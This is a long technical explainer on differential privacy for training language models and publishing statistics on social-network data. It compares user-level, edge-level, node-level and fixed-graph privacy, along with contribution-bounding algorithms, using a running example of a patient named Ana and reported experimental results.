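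The cap on examples per person matters as much as the method. Ganesh and Charles (2025) explain in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* that if the cap is high enough to keep everyone's text, the noise has to cover the few people who post the most. A low cap discards a lot of text. When sampling examples, a cap near the median number of examples per person worked well, which was about 128 on Stack Overflow and 16 for the news data. When sampling people, including more people worked better than including more posts from each. For about the same amount of computation, taking 64 examples from each of 4,096 people gave a lower loss than taking 256 from each of 1,000, a common choice in earlier work.

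The privacy budgets (ε) in these experiments are useful for comparing methods, but they are not guarantees. The team shuffled the data to form batches, while their accounting assumed random sampling, and they warn against reporting such figures for sensitive data. For the news data, they also calculated ε as if there were ten times as many users as there were.

Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested the same two approaches on a smaller model, the 125-million-parameter GPT-2. They used 240,173 training records from the Enron emails and treated each sender as the unit of privacy. The table shows perplexity (lower is better).

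| ε per sender | Sampling emails | Sampling senders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.28 | 35.08 |
| 1 | 33.50 | 33.36 |
| 3 | 31.01 | 30.98 |
| 8 | 28.51 | 28.32 |

The choice of method hardly matters here. Adding privacy worsens the results far more, since both methods scored below 20 without it. On a second dataset, made up of book summaries, sampling by summary (the equivalent of sampling by email) was very slightly ahead at ε = 8.

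Contributions can be very unequal. In the Enron data, the median sender wrote two of the training records and the most prolific wrote 5,049, so capping each sender at ten records discards more than half of the records. When sampling emails, a cap of five still gave better results than a cap of ten at ε = 1, because the benefit of less noise outweighed the loss of text, but a cap of ten was better at ε = 8.

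Theory suggests that private training should be easier when people have many posts. *Learning with User-Level Privacy* (2021) proves that for several learning problems, the error added by privacy falls in proportion to 1/√m when each user supplies m samples. Chua and colleagues checked whether a later algorithm with the best proven rate would help on their data. In most settings, it would add less noise than ordinary user sampling only if people's average gradients differed by no more than about a tenth of the clipping limit. The actual differences were about as large as the limit. The theory assumes that everyone's text comes from the same source, but Enron's employees evidently wrote too differently for that assumption to hold.

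### Google's keyboard

Google uses this kind of protection in Gboard, its phone keyboard. *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2022) describes the company's first model with a formal guarantee, which predicts the next word in Spanish. The model is trained by federated learning, which means the training text stays on the phones. In each round, several thousand phones each compute an update from the text they hold, clip it and send it to a server, which sums the updates and adds noise. Clipping gives every phone's update the same maximum size, whether its owner typed ten sentences or ten thousand.

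The usual accounting for DP-SGD assumes that the server chooses phones at random, which it can't do here because a phone takes part only when it is charging and has an unmetered connection. Google therefore used DP-FTRL, which adds noise to the running total of the updates and does not rely on random sampling. Its privacy budget depends on how often one phone takes part and how many rounds pass in between. A timer on each phone kept it from training again for two to six days after it took part.

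*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports on more than twenty of these models. For the seven that rank candidate words as people type, ε ranges from 5.13 for Russian to 9.56 for Portuguese in Portugal, with δ = 10⁻¹⁰. The number of phones explains much of the difference. The Russian model had an estimated 6.6 million phones to draw on, and none took part more than three times in 870 rounds, whereas the Portuguese model had 830,000, and some could take part seven times in 430 rounds.

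Privacy made these models only slightly less useful. In live tests, people picked the private US English model's suggestions 0.39% less often than those of the non-private model it replaced. In five European languages, the private models replaced much simpler ones, and people picked suggestions 3% to 8% more often. Google Research's *Synthetic and federated* reports that every production Gboard language model trained on user data now has a DP guarantee.

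However, predicting the next word on a phone is a modest task, and the 2023 models had at most 6.4 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as VaultGemma. Google also pretrained them on public web text without DP, so the guarantee does not cover that text.

### One person, several accounts

Gboard's privacy unit is a device. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to user-level privacy only for people with one device. Someone who types Russian on a phone and a tablet counts as two units, and the generic conversion raises their ε from 5.13 to 10.26.

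Accounts cause the same problem on a social network. Suppose Ana posts in the patients' forum from a second account under an invented name. If the developer treats each account as a user, the guarantee holds for each account, but a fact she mentions from both has weaker protection. The developer could merge the accounts by matching email addresses, devices or writing style, but that would create a record connecting Ana to the forum, which she used the second account to avoid. A shared family account is less of a worry, because all its members' posts are inside one unit.

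Developers who scrape the web without account names could treat each website as a user, as Charles and colleagues did with news articles. This protects Ana very well if all her posts are on one site. But an entire social network then counts as one user, so a cap of 16 examples per user would discard almost everything on it.

A platform that has account names but does not want to link accounts could instead publish its privacy budget for two or three accounts together, using the direct calculation for groups. Ana could then see how strong the guarantee is for someone with a second account, without telling the platform that she has one.

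## What do edge-level and node-level privacy protect?

A social network's operator may want to publish statistics about relationships, such as how many there are or how often two friends of the same person are friends with each other. Kobbi Nissim and two colleagues published the first differentially private computations of this kind in 2007. Because the dataset is a graph, applying differential privacy requires deciding which graphs count as adjacent. Hay, Miklau and Jensen (2009), in *Enabling accurate analysis of private network data*, explain that this is harder than for an ordinary table, where each person's private information sits in one row, because a relationship belongs to two people.

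### Removing a tie or removing a person

Write a graph as G = (V, E), where V is the set of people and E is the set of ties between them. Mueller, Usynin and colleagues (2022), in *Sok*, a survey of the field, give the two main adjacency rules. Edge-level adjacency removes one edge e and leaves the people alone. Node-level adjacency removes one person v together with E(v), all the edges that touch v:

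$$\text{edge-level:}\quad V'=V,\;\; E'=E\setminus\{e\}$$

$$\text{node-level:}\quad V'=V\setminus\{v\},\;\; E'=E\setminus E(v)$$

An algorithm has edge-level or node-level privacy if it satisfies the usual (ε, δ) inequality for every pair of graphs that are adjacent under the corresponding rule. In Ana's graph, removing the edge between Ana and Carla leaves Ana's ties to Ben and Deniz, while removing Ana leaves the other three people with no ties.

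Papers differ on the details of node-level adjacency. *Analyzing Graphs with Node Differential Privacy* (Kasiviswanathan, Nissim and colleagues, 2013) also allows "rewiring", which replaces one person's ties with any others. *Node-Private Community Detection in Stochastic Block Models* (Klopp and Zadik, 2026) keeps the set of people fixed and changes only one person's ties. This second version protects everything about Ana's ties but not the fact that she has an account.

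Node-level privacy implies edge-level privacy. Deleting Ana's tie to Carla is one way of rewiring Ana, so under the rewiring rule the same ε and δ apply to that tie. If the rule only allows adding or removing people, deleting the tie takes two steps (remove Ana, then put her back without it), and ε doubles.

Edge-level privacy does not imply node-level privacy. An algorithm that publishes the complete list of users has edge-level privacy with ε = 0, because removing an edge doesn't change the list, but it reveals who is on the network. Group privacy extends the edge-level guarantee to all of a person's ties, but at ε = 1 per edge, Ana's three ties together have an ε of 3, and somebody with 800 ties has an ε of 800.

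### What the operator can tell Ana

With edge-level privacy and a small ε, the operator's statistics will reveal almost nothing about whether Ana follows Carla, but they may still reveal how well connected Ana is.

Hay and colleagues show why with the example of Alice, a karate club member with two friends in the club. The operator publishes her degree using the Laplace mechanism, which adds random noise whose average size is the sensitivity divided by ε. Adding or removing one edge changes Alice's degree by at most 1, so the sensitivity is 1. In 95% of cases, the noise is smaller than 3 at ε = 1 and smaller than 30 at ε = 0.1.

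Noise of up to 3 hides a good deal about someone with two friends, but the noise does not grow with the degree. If Ana had 800 friends, the published figure would probably be between 797 and 803. The operator could even publish everyone's degree at once with noise only twice as large, since one edge changes only two people's degrees.

Edge-level privacy also doesn't hide roughly how many ties a person has to a particular group. Suppose 60 of Ana's contacts belong to the patients' forum. One edge changes that number by at most 1, so the operator could publish it as 60 plus or minus 3 without breaking the guarantee, and readers would infer that Ana is probably a patient too. *Gaydar* (Jernigan and Mistree, 2009), which Kasiviswanathan and colleagues cite, shows how Facebook friendships expose people's sexual orientation.

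With node-level privacy, the operator's statistics would probably look much the same if Ana had never joined. This protects how many ties she has, whom they connect her to and, unless the definition keeps the set of people fixed, whether she is in the data at all.

Kasiviswanathan and colleagues report an objection by Kifer and Machanavajjhala that even node-level privacy doesn't cover all of a person's effects on a network, because these go beyond the person's own ties. If Ana introduced Carla to Deniz and the two became friends, their friendship stays in the graph when Ana is removed, much as Ben's reply about Ana's surgery stays in the text.

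### Definitions in between

Under k-edge privacy, adjacent graphs differ in at most k edges. *Private Graph Data Release* (Li, Purcell and colleagues, 2021) gives a general definition of this form, in which the distance between two graphs is at most k. With k = 150, a privacy budget of ε covers all the ties of anyone who has up to 150. A person with 800 ties needs six groups of up to 150, so the budget for all of them together is 6ε. For the same ε, the noise in an edge count is 150 times as large as under edge-level privacy.

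In *What Should We Protect?*, Task and Clifton (2014) introduced out-link privacy, which is designed for networks where ties have a direction. Two graphs are adjacent if they differ only in one person's outgoing links, which on Ana's network are the accounts that person follows. Li and colleagues classify out-link privacy as a form of edge-level privacy, while Jiang, Pei and colleagues (2021), in *Applications of Differential Privacy in Social Network Analysis*, treat it as a separate type.

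Out-link privacy is stronger than edge-level privacy and weaker than node-level privacy. Each follow is an outgoing link from someone, so out-link privacy protects every individual follow. It also protects all the follows one person makes as a single unit, which edge-level privacy does not. Ana's three ties are all outgoing, so they form one unit. But if 800 people followed her, those follows would belong to those 800 people's units, and the operator could publish her follower count almost exactly. A mutual follow consists of two links from different people, so the guarantee for hiding both directions weakens from ε to 2ε.

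Under out-link privacy, some statistics need very little noise. For example, changing one person's outgoing links changes the number of users who follow more than 100 accounts by at most 1. Removing a person can change this number by the size of the whole network. If everyone else follows exactly 101 accounts, including Carla's, removing Carla brings them all down to 100.

Edge-level privacy also works for directed relationships such as follows. *Differentially private estimation in a class of directed network models* (2022) applies it to two lists, one showing how many accounts each person follows and the other how many followers each person has. If Ana unfollows Carla, Ana's entry in the first list and Carla's entry in the second each fall by 1, so the total change is 2.

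Edge-level, k-edge and out-link privacy normally compare graphs with identical profiles, so they would not protect attributes such as age or home town, and the operator could publish Ana's profile in full. In 2009, Hay and colleagues left open how best to protect ties and attributes together. As Mueller and colleagues describe it, node-level privacy covers the attributes stored with a person, because removing the person removes them too. Attributes stored elsewhere, for example in someone else's contact list, would need a different rule, as would messages that involve several people at once.

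### How much one person can change

The loss of accuracy under node-level privacy is easiest to see in two simple statistics, the numbers of edges and triangles (groups of three people who are all connected to one another). This table gives the most that each statistic can change in an undirected graph of n people, with figures for n = 1,000 in brackets.

| What changes | Edge count | Triangle count |
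|---|---|---|
| One edge | 1 | n − 2 (998) |
| Ten edges | 10 | 10(n − 2) (9,980) |
| One person | n − 1 (999) | (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 (498,501) |

The edge between Ana and Carla forms a triangle with each person connected to both of them. There are n − 2 other people, so removing the edge can destroy up to n − 2 triangles. If everyone is connected to everyone else, Ana forms a triangle with every pair of the other n − 1 people, which makes (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 triangles.

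Suppose the 1,000 people have ten ties each on average, which makes 5,000 edges. At ε = 1, the noise in the edge count averages 1 under edge-level privacy and 999, about a fifth of the true count, under node-level privacy. For the triangle count, node-level noise averages nearly 500,000, which is about three times the most triangles that 5,000 edges can form (about 163,000).

Larger networks don't solve the problem. *N2E* (Hu, Ding and Dong, 2025) uses an email network, EUEmail, with 265,009 nodes and 364,481 edges. The average degree is less than 3, but one node has 7,636 ties. The distribution has a heavy tail, meaning most people have few connections and a handful have thousands. Node-level noise must be large enough to hide a person connected to everyone else, whether or not such a person exists. At ε = 0.8, its average size would be about 331,000, almost as large as the edge count.

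### Capping ties without leaking

The standard remedy is to cap the number of ties per person at some D. If no graph could exceed the cap, removing one person would change the edge count by at most D, so the noise could be much smaller. But real graphs do exceed the cap, and dropping the surplus edges can reveal who is in the data.

In a network of 1,000 people with exactly ten ties each, a rule that deletes everyone with more than ten ties deletes nobody, so the edge count is 5,000. If one newcomer joins and is connected to all of them, everyone has more than ten ties, so the rule deletes the entire network and the count falls to zero. If the operator adds noise suited to a cap of ten, anyone who sees the result can tell whether the newcomer was there.

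Removing people's excess edges instead of the people themselves can also fail. In another of Hu and colleagues' examples, people stand in a ring, each connected to two neighbours, and the cap is two. The operator puts all edges in a fixed order and keeps an edge only if it is among the first two for both people it connects. A newcomer who is connected to everybody, and whose edges come first, takes up one of each person's two places, and only three edges remain, however large the ring was.

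The operator also cannot measure the highest degree in the network and set the noise to match, because the amount of noise would then reveal whether anyone had an enormous number of ties. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues make the same point about any noise set directly by the sensitivity of the actual graph.

Their solution is to replace the edge count with a calculation that gives the same answer when nobody exceeds the cap and remains stable when somebody does. It amounts to this:

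1. Let each edge count for any amount between 0 and 1.
2. Require the edges of each person to count for at most D in total.
3. Find the largest total that the whole graph can reach under these limits.

If nobody has more than D ties, every edge can count in full, so the total is the true edge count. Otherwise, the total may be lower, but adding or removing one person still changes it by at most D. The operator can therefore add noise with an average size of D/ε, which is ten when D = 10 and ε = 1. In the network of 1,000 people with ten ties each, the newcomer changes the total from 5,000 to 5,005.

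This is called a Lipschitz extension because it extends a calculation that is stable on graphs below the cap to all graphs while keeping it stable. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues compute it by solving a network flow problem, and use a related method to count triangles. *Efficient Lipschitz Extensions for High-Dimensional Graph Statistics and Node Private Degree Distributions* (2015) develops extensions for publishing how degrees are distributed.

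The privacy guarantee holds for every possible graph, but for accuracy Kasiviswanathan and colleagues have to assume that very high degrees are rare. They argue that the standard models of social networks all satisfy this assumption, including models with heavy tails. When it fails, the answer can be badly wrong.

### Recent results

Many statistics have an algorithm for edge-level privacy but none for node-level privacy. Hu and colleagues' system, N2E ("node-to-edge"), can turn any edge-level algorithm into a node-level one. It first chooses a cap by trying 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. For each, it estimates the smallest number of people it would have to remove so that nobody left exceeds the cap. Adding one person to the network can increase this number by at most 1, because that person can always be removed again, so a little noise is enough to hide anyone's effect on it. N2E stops when the noisy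 number is close to zero, then raises the cap by a safety margin.

It then trims the graph with the same rule that failed on the ring, where everybody reached the cap. The rule works here because very few people do. If k people have at least τ ties, two node-adjacent graphs differ by at most τ + k edges after trimming at τ. With N2E's choice of cap, τ + k is at most 2τ except with a tiny probability, which is included in δ. N2E then runs the edge-level algorithm on the trimmed graph, with the remaining budget divided by 2τ. Group privacy over 2τ edges gives the node-level guarantee.

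(The proof uses the faulty shortcut for δ described earlier. Correcting it would increase the overall δ by about 7% at ε = 0.8. The mistake does not affect the edge counts below, because Laplace noise has a δ of zero.)

Hu and colleagues tested N2E on seven graphs with ε = 0.8. The error in the edge count was between 0.12% and 0.76% on six of them and 6.2% on the seventh, EUEmail. Their tests with fixed caps also show how much the choice of cap matters. In DBLP, a network that links academics who have collaborated, the highest degree is 343.

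| Cap | Error on EUEmail | Error on DBLP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 88.4% | 36.0% |
| 256 | 44.5% | 0.04% |
| 4,096 | 3.9% | 0.8% |
| 16,384 | 14.4% | 1.9% |
| Chosen by N2E | 6.2% | 0.2% |

A low cap discards most of popular people's ties, and a high cap requires more noise. The best fixed caps beat N2E, but an operator could find them only by comparing the results with the true count, which would use the private data again.

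These errors are averages over ten runs, excluding the two best and the two worst, so an operator who runs N2E once could get a noticeably larger error. A competing method, Gem-EC, was about as accurate on most of the graphs and much faster, though its error on EUEmail was 10.8%. N2E was much less accurate on a harder statistic, the number of two-edge paths, with an error of 43% on EUEmail and between 3% and 11% on the other graphs. A person with thousands of ties is in the middle of millions of these paths, so the cap removes a large part of the total.

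Some tasks resist node-level privacy however clever the algorithm is. Klopp and Zadik studied community detection, which sorts people into groups by looking at who is connected to whom. They proved that any method with node-level privacy and δ = 0 must sometimes fail to sort everyone correctly, with a probability of at least

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{2\varepsilon}}$$

At ε = 1 that is 12%. Reducing the risk of failure to one in n requires an ε of about half the natural logarithm of n, which is 3.5 for a thousand people and 6.9 for a million. They also showed that their own method works with an ε that grows with the logarithm of n. Under edge-level privacy, earlier methods could recover the groups with an ε that does not have to grow with the network.

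A method that always puts Ana in the right group must depend on her ties as a whole, and node-level privacy limits how strongly any output can depend on them. Edge-level privacy allows this dependence because no single tie decides which group she belongs to. If the groups are the patients of one clinic and everybody else, an edge-level method can correctly identify whether Ana is a patient while still protecting each of her ties.

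## Whose privacy is protected in a conversation?

If the developer attributes each message only to its author, Ben's question about Ana's knee surgery counts as his data, so Ana's user-level guarantee does not cover it.

In *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) use a divorce to illustrate the same problem. Alice tells Bob about her divorce, Bob asks who will have custody of the children, and he later tells Charlie. Deleting everything Alice wrote leaves both of Bob's messages in the data, and deleting her whole conversation with Bob still leaves his message to Charlie. They also found an Enron email in which an employee sent a colleague his wife's social security number. She didn't work at Enron, so if each email counts as its sender's data, none of the emails count as hers.

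Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models only on text that people explicitly meant for the public. That would exclude most of the text on a social network. A less drastic remedy is to treat one message as the data of several people.

### Three definitions for shared messages

Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025), in *It's My Data Too*, represent the dataset as a hypergraph. An edge in an ordinary graph joins two people, while a hyperedge can join any number. Each person is a node, and each message is a hyperedge that joins everyone involved in it. The dataset is a list of pairs

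$$D=\big((x_1,e_1),\ldots,(x_m,e_m)\big)$$

where xᵢ is the text of a message and eᵢ is the set of people involved. For Ben's reply, x is his question and e is {Ana, Ben}. The model trains only on the texts. The developer decides who counts as involved, and attributing every message to its author alone gives back ordinary user-level privacy.

They compare three adjacency rules:

- **Edge-data privacy** changes the text of one message. This is record-level privacy under another name, because it ignores the sets of people.
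- **Fixed-graph privacy** changes the text of any or all messages that involve one person u. Every eᵢ stays the same, and so does xᵢ whenever u is not in eᵢ.
- **Node-level privacy** removes a person together with every message that involves them, so D′ contains only the pairs in which u is not in eᵢ.

| What an attacker might want to learn | Edge-data | Fixed-graph | Node-level |
|---|---|---|---|
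| What Ben's reply said | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Something that recurs in many of Ana's messages | Weakly protected | Protected | Protected |
| Whom Ana exchanged messages with, and how often | Not protected | Not protected | Protected |
| What Ben told Carla about Ana's surgery | Protected as one message | Protected as Ben's and Carla's data | Protected as Ben's and Carla's data |

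For Ana, fixed-graph privacy compares the real dataset with one in which every message she sent or received, including Ben's reply, is blank. Under attribution by author, an attacker who knew the rest of the data already knew about the surgery. Under fixed-graph privacy, such an attacker would have to guess, unless somebody discussed the surgery in a message Ana neither sent nor received.

Fixed-graph privacy formally protects only what people said, not who talked to whom, because the two datasets it compares always have the same hypergraph. An algorithm that published the complete list of who had messaged whom, without the texts, would satisfy it with ε = 0. Ganesh and colleagues therefore say that the developer should keep the hypergraph confidential.

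### Choosing which messages to keep

When each post has only one author, a developer can average the gradients of each person's posts and clip the average. This does not work for shared messages, because Ben's reply would count towards both Ana's average and his own. Changing the text of Ana's messages would therefore change the averages of everyone she had corresponded with, and the gradient sum could change by much more than the clipping limit C.

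Ganesh and colleagues use contribution bounding instead. They select messages so that nobody is involved in more than k of them, train with DP-SGD on the selection, and calculate the privacy budget for k examples changing together. The selection uses none of the privacy budget under fixed-graph privacy, because it depends on who is involved in each message and not on the text.

If every message has one author, the developer can keep any k messages from each person. If messages are shared, each message kept counts toward the limit of k for everyone in it. Finding the largest selection that stays within everyone's limit is then NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm can solve every large case in a reasonable time.

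The proof uses a well-known hard puzzle called independent set. Given some points, a few of them joined by lines, the task is to choose as many points as possible with no two joined. Turn each point into a message, and each line into a person involved in the two messages at its ends. With k = 1, nobody may be in two selected messages, so a permitted selection of messages is exactly a set of points with no two joined. A fast method for contribution bounding would therefore solve the puzzle as well. The problem remains hard even if no message involves more than three people. (If none involves more than two, it becomes a matching problem, which has fast algorithms.)

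The team's greedy algorithm settles for a good selection. It sorts the messages by the number of people involved, fewest first, and goes through them once. It keeps a message if everyone involved still has a free place. Here is how it handles five messages with k = 2, in a pattern taken from an example in their paper:

| Message | People involved | Decision | Places used so far |
|---|---|---|---|
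| Ben asks about the surgery | Ana, Ben | Keep | Ana 1, Ben 1 |
| Deniz asks Ben to go running | Ben, Deniz | Keep | Ana 1, Ben 2, Deniz 1 |
| Carla sends Ben a recipe | Ben, Carla | Drop, Ben is full | No change |
| Deniz thanks Carla for a lift | Carla, Deniz | Keep | Ana 1, Ben 2, Carla 1, Deniz 2 |
| Carla invites Ana and Ben to dinner | Ana, Ben, Carla | Drop, Ben is full | No change |

At most three messages can be kept here, because Ben is in four of the five and only two of those can stay. The greedy algorithm doesn't always keep the maximum. Suppose k = 1, and Ana wrote to Ben, Ben to Carla, and Carla to Deniz. If the algorithm processes Ben's message to Carla first, it keeps only that one, though it could have kept the other two.

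It also has to process messages one at a time, which is too slow for very large datasets. In *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (2025), Cohen-Addad, Epasto and colleagues propose a version that can run on many machines. In each round, each user proposes as many messages as they have free places, usually following a random order shared by all users. The algorithm keeps a message only if everyone involved in it proposed it in that round. With the order in the table, it would find the same three messages in a single round. The paper reports no experiments, so it isn't clear how much data the method keeps on a real network.

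### How far this falls short of node-level privacy

Removing Ana from the example does more than remove her own messages from the training data. Ben then has room for Carla's recipe, so the algorithm keeps it. The recipe has nothing to do with Ana, but it is in the training data only if she isn't on the network.

Removing one person can change the algorithm's entire selection of messages. Suppose a thousand people are in a row, each has exchanged one message with the next, and the limit is one message per person. Working along the row, the algorithm keeps the first message, the third, the fifth and so on. If the first person had never joined, it would keep the second, the fourth, the sixth and so on. Hundreds of selected messages would change, but DP-SGD's noise covers only k changes.

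Ganesh and colleagues give two reasons for accepting the weaker definition. First, protecting the contents of everything a person sent or received is already a substantial guarantee. Second, their method uses the hypergraph only to select messages and ignores it during training, so a violation of node-level privacy can come only from a correlation between who is involved in a message and what it says. In the row of a thousand people, the trained model would expose the first person only if the odd and even messages differed recognisably, for example if the odd ones were in Turkish and the even ones in English. Considering the messages in random order would usually stop the chain reaction after a few people. The only other counterexamples the team knows of are similarly fragile.

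They leave two questions open. The first is whether anyone can design a node-private algorithm with similar accuracy and speed. Even counting hyperedges with node-level privacy currently means solving an optimisation problem with a variable for every hyperedge. Training would require solving a similar problem for each parameter at each step, or about 10¹⁴ times for a run the size of VaultGemma's. The second question is whether a practical attack on their select-then-train method exists for realistic data, which they think is unlikely but have not ruled out.

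Their first reason is convincing for office email, where colleagues are expected to write to each other, but much less convincing for the patients' forum, where the fact that two people exchanged any message may itself be secret.

### A test on scientific abstracts

Ganesh and colleagues tested contribution bounding on abstracts from arXiv, a repository of scientific papers, and attributed each abstract to all its authors. They used about 1.7 million abstracts for training. They could also use an exact solver to find the largest possible selection of abstracts at low contribution limits, but it did not finish for limits above three.

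| Most papers per author | Kept by the greedy algorithm | Largest possible selection | Greedy as a share of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 370,019 | 374,663 | 98.8% |
| 3 | 475,831 | 482,128 | 98.7% |

So the difficulty of finding the largest selection hardly matters here. Using the greedy selection instead raised the required noise by at most 1.25% and the final model's loss by at most 0.25%. The limit on papers per author is a much bigger drawback, since it discards 78% of the abstracts when set at two and 72% when set at three.

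A variant of the algorithm goes through the data repeatedly, adding another copy of an abstract whenever all its authors are still below their limit. With a limit of three, this produced 651,409 examples, but still only 475,831 different abstracts. The team used the selections to fine-tune BERT-Tiny, a small model that fills in missing words, with ε from 4 to 64. Allowing copies gave a lower loss at every ε and every limit, because a larger training set needs less noise for the same privacy budget.

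The greedy algorithm favours papers with few authors, because they count towards fewer authors' limits. To measure the effect of this bias, the team trained on random abstracts instead, with the same number of examples and the same noise. This gave a noticeably lower loss, but the random selection ignored the limit, so it did not have the same privacy guarantee. Greedy selection raised the loss by an amount comparable to dividing ε by √2 or more, for example reducing it from 8 to 5.7. Abstracts with more authors than the median were at least as useful as a random mixture, so the algorithm was discarding useful training data.

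Alternating between papers with few authors and papers with many authors improved accuracy on an artificial dataset but not on the abstracts, where keeping as many examples as possible worked best at every ε.

The budgets are useful for comparing methods but are not guarantees for the trained models, because the accounting used batch sizes at least four times as large as the real ones. Abstracts are also an easier test than social media, because most researchers write few papers, whereas Ana has 40 posts of her own. With a limit of ten, those posts would fill all her places before the greedy algorithm reached any replies. It would certainly drop Ben's question, which protects the information about her surgery very well. But if most users post as much as she does, the training data would contain almost no conversation, and a developer who wants a chatbot would have to reserve some places for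 replies.

In artificial networks, the greedy algorithm kept a smaller share of the data when a few people had most of the messages than when messages were spread evenly, and this gap widened as the network grew.

### Spacing out each person's messages

DP-MF, another name for the DP-FTRL method that Google uses for its keyboard, correlates the noise across training steps so that later noise cancels part of the earlier noise. On the abstracts, DP-MF did worse than DP-SGD at every ε. One reason is that, when messages belong to several people, nobody had found a way to combine DP-MF with privacy amplification, the extra privacy gained by hiding which steps use a message.

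The standard way of combining them when each example has only one owner is to divide the examples into b groups and sample from each group in turn. All of a person's messages would have to be in the same group, so the developer would have to discard messages between people in different groups. If every pair of users had exchanged one message, only about one in b messages would remain.

Dong and Ganesh (2026), in *Privacy Amplification for BandMF via b-Min-Sep Subsampling*, avoid dividing people into groups. Their method, b-min-sep subsampling, forms each batch as follows:

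1. Draw each message with the same small probability, independently of the others.
2. Discard a drawn message if it shares a person with any message drawn in the previous b − 1 steps.
3. Train on the messages that remain.

With b = 3, if the algorithm draws Ben's reply at step 10, it cannot use any message involving Ana or Ben at step 11 or 12. Each person's messages are therefore used in at most one of any three consecutive steps, although a single batch may contain several of them. This spacing makes the correlated noise simple enough to analyse.

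The rule applies even if the algorithm drew Ben's reply and then discarded it. Counting only the messages that were used would exclude fewer messages, but the proof fails for that version because someone else's message could block one of Ana's at an early step and so allow more of hers in later. Dong and Ganesh conjecture that the same guarantee still holds.

They tested the method on the abstracts after removing single-author papers and limiting each author to two papers, which left about 300,000 training examples, including copies. DP-SGD had the lowest loss at ε = 1, and the new method had the lowest at ε = 2, 4, 8 and 16. With b = 1 and uncorrelated noise, the new method is DP-SGD, so it did worse at ε = 1 only because they did not include that setting. The accounting relies on simulating the privacy loss many times, which can be slow. For a confidential production model with ε = 10,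 checking each candidate noise level took 300 days of processor time, spread over 150 processors. The resulting noise multiplier was 0.47 instead of 0.627.

All this makes training with fixed-graph privacy more accurate. It doesn't change the definition, so the pattern of who talks to whom still has no formal protection.

### Threads, mentions, quotes and group chats

Email makes it easy to identify the people in a conversation because every message lists its sender and recipients. Social networks also record much about who is involved, but the developer has to decide how to use that information.

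| Kind of message | People the platform can identify | People it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | The author and the person answered | Anyone they discuss |
| Mention | The author and every tagged account | People named without a tag |
| Quote | The author of the new post and of the quoted one | Authors of copied text or screenshots |
| Group chat | The sender and all members | Anyone the group discusses |

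Suppose Carla joins the thread and answers Ben, "She's had trouble with that knee for years." The platform records a message from Carla to Ben. To include Ana, the developer could attribute each reply to everyone who posted earlier in the thread. This rule is sensible for short threads, but in a thread with 200 participants, a late reply would use up a place for every one of them.

Group chats have the same difficulty. If each message in a 50-member chat counts toward every member's limit of ten, the developer can keep at most ten messages from the chat. If one member has already reached the limit through other conversations, the developer can keep none. Attributing messages only to their senders would let the developer keep more, but a member whose illness the others discussed would lose protection for those messages.

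Mentions of famous people create a problem because if half a million posts tag the same politician, at most ten can stay. Cohen-Addad and colleagues allow each person a separate limit, so the developer could give the politician a much higher limit and a weaker guarantee. A developer might reasonably find this acceptable for a public figure's official account, but less so for a private person whom thousands of strangers suddenly tag in abusive posts.

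Packing strangers' posts into one training sequence also makes it harder to protect each person, because the sequence then involves all of those strangers and everyone they mention. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend turning packing off when fine-tuning with standard private training software, because using it safely requires careful changes to the sensitivity and the privacy accounting.

### When nobody has tagged the people involved

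Protecting people rather than accounts would require every text to have a stable, correct label for each person associated with it. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, this is "essentially never the case in practice". Ganesh and colleagues assume the labels are readily available, as they are for email. They suggest making extra assumptions or going back to one owner per example when labels aren't readily available, as with faces in photographs.

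Even a company with complete account records can lack labels identifying everyone whose information appears in a conversation. *IDP-Bench (2026)*, a test of how language models handle other people's information, cites a journalist who shared WhatsApp messages with a chatbot to get help with an article. The chatbot's records would list only the journalist as a user, although the messages contained information about other people.

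It is even harder to tell whose information a dataset contains when the text is scraped. A web page may show that one post replies to another, but a scraper that keeps only the words loses that link. Brown and colleagues note that it is typically impossible to match individual pieces of information in such datasets unambiguously to their owners.

One possible remedy is to look for names in the text. In *User-Entity Differential Privacy in Learning Natural Language Models*, Lai, Phan and colleagues (2022) define two datasets as adjacent if they differ in one user and one sensitive entity, such as a person's name or a phone number. The unit of protection includes everything the user wrote and every sentence containing the entity, whoever wrote it. If Carla told Deniz that Ana had had surgery, this definition would cover Carla's sentence even though she never tagged Ana.

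The method depends on software to find the entities. In tests by Lai and colleagues, the software found over 94% of the sensitive items that human annotators had marked. To cover the rest, they treat every sentence in which the software finds nothing as its own entity. A missed name therefore still has some protection, but only one sentence at a time. Names are also poor identifiers of people. Everyone called Ana would share one entity, while a friend's nickname for one of them would be a separate entity.

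Ben's reply, "How's your knee after the surgery?", contains no name, so the software would have nothing to link to Ana. A model that memorises the reply gives away very little if the scraper stored it on its own. But if the scraper stored the whole thread as one text, Ana's name is just above the question, and the model can learn the two together.

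## Does protecting each text record hide who follows whom?

Record-level privacy protects a relationship well if only one record shows it, but hardly at all if hundreds do. For example, only Ana's own page shows that she follows Deniz, while two pages show her tie to Carla. Suppose also that Ben has tagged her in 300 of his posts.

Assume that each profile page fills one sequence, and that ε = 2 limits the effect of replacing one sequence with any other. (Under the blanking rule behind *VaultGemma*'s published guarantee, swapping one page for another counts as two changes, so its ε of 2 becomes 4.)

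### Counting the records

A tie is a yes-or-no fact, so what the attacker believed beforehand matters as much as the privacy budget ε. If an attacker knows all the training text except the k records that state the tie, then, ignoring δ, access to the model can multiply the attacker's odds that the tie exists by at most e^(kε).

| Records that state the tie | Combined ε | Highest final estimate, starting from 1% | Highest final estimate, starting from 50% |
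|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Deniz) | 2 | 6.9% | 88% |
| 2 (Carla) | 4 | 36% | 98% |
| 3 | 6 | 80% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 10 | 99.6% | over 99.99% |

A colleague who knows that Ana and Deniz have twenty friends in common might well put the chance that one follows the other at 50% before seeing any record, and the guarantee then offers little protection. A stranger who picks names at random starts much lower. If Ana follows three of 100,000 users, the chance that she follows a given one is 0.003%, and a single record can raise that to at most about 0.02%.

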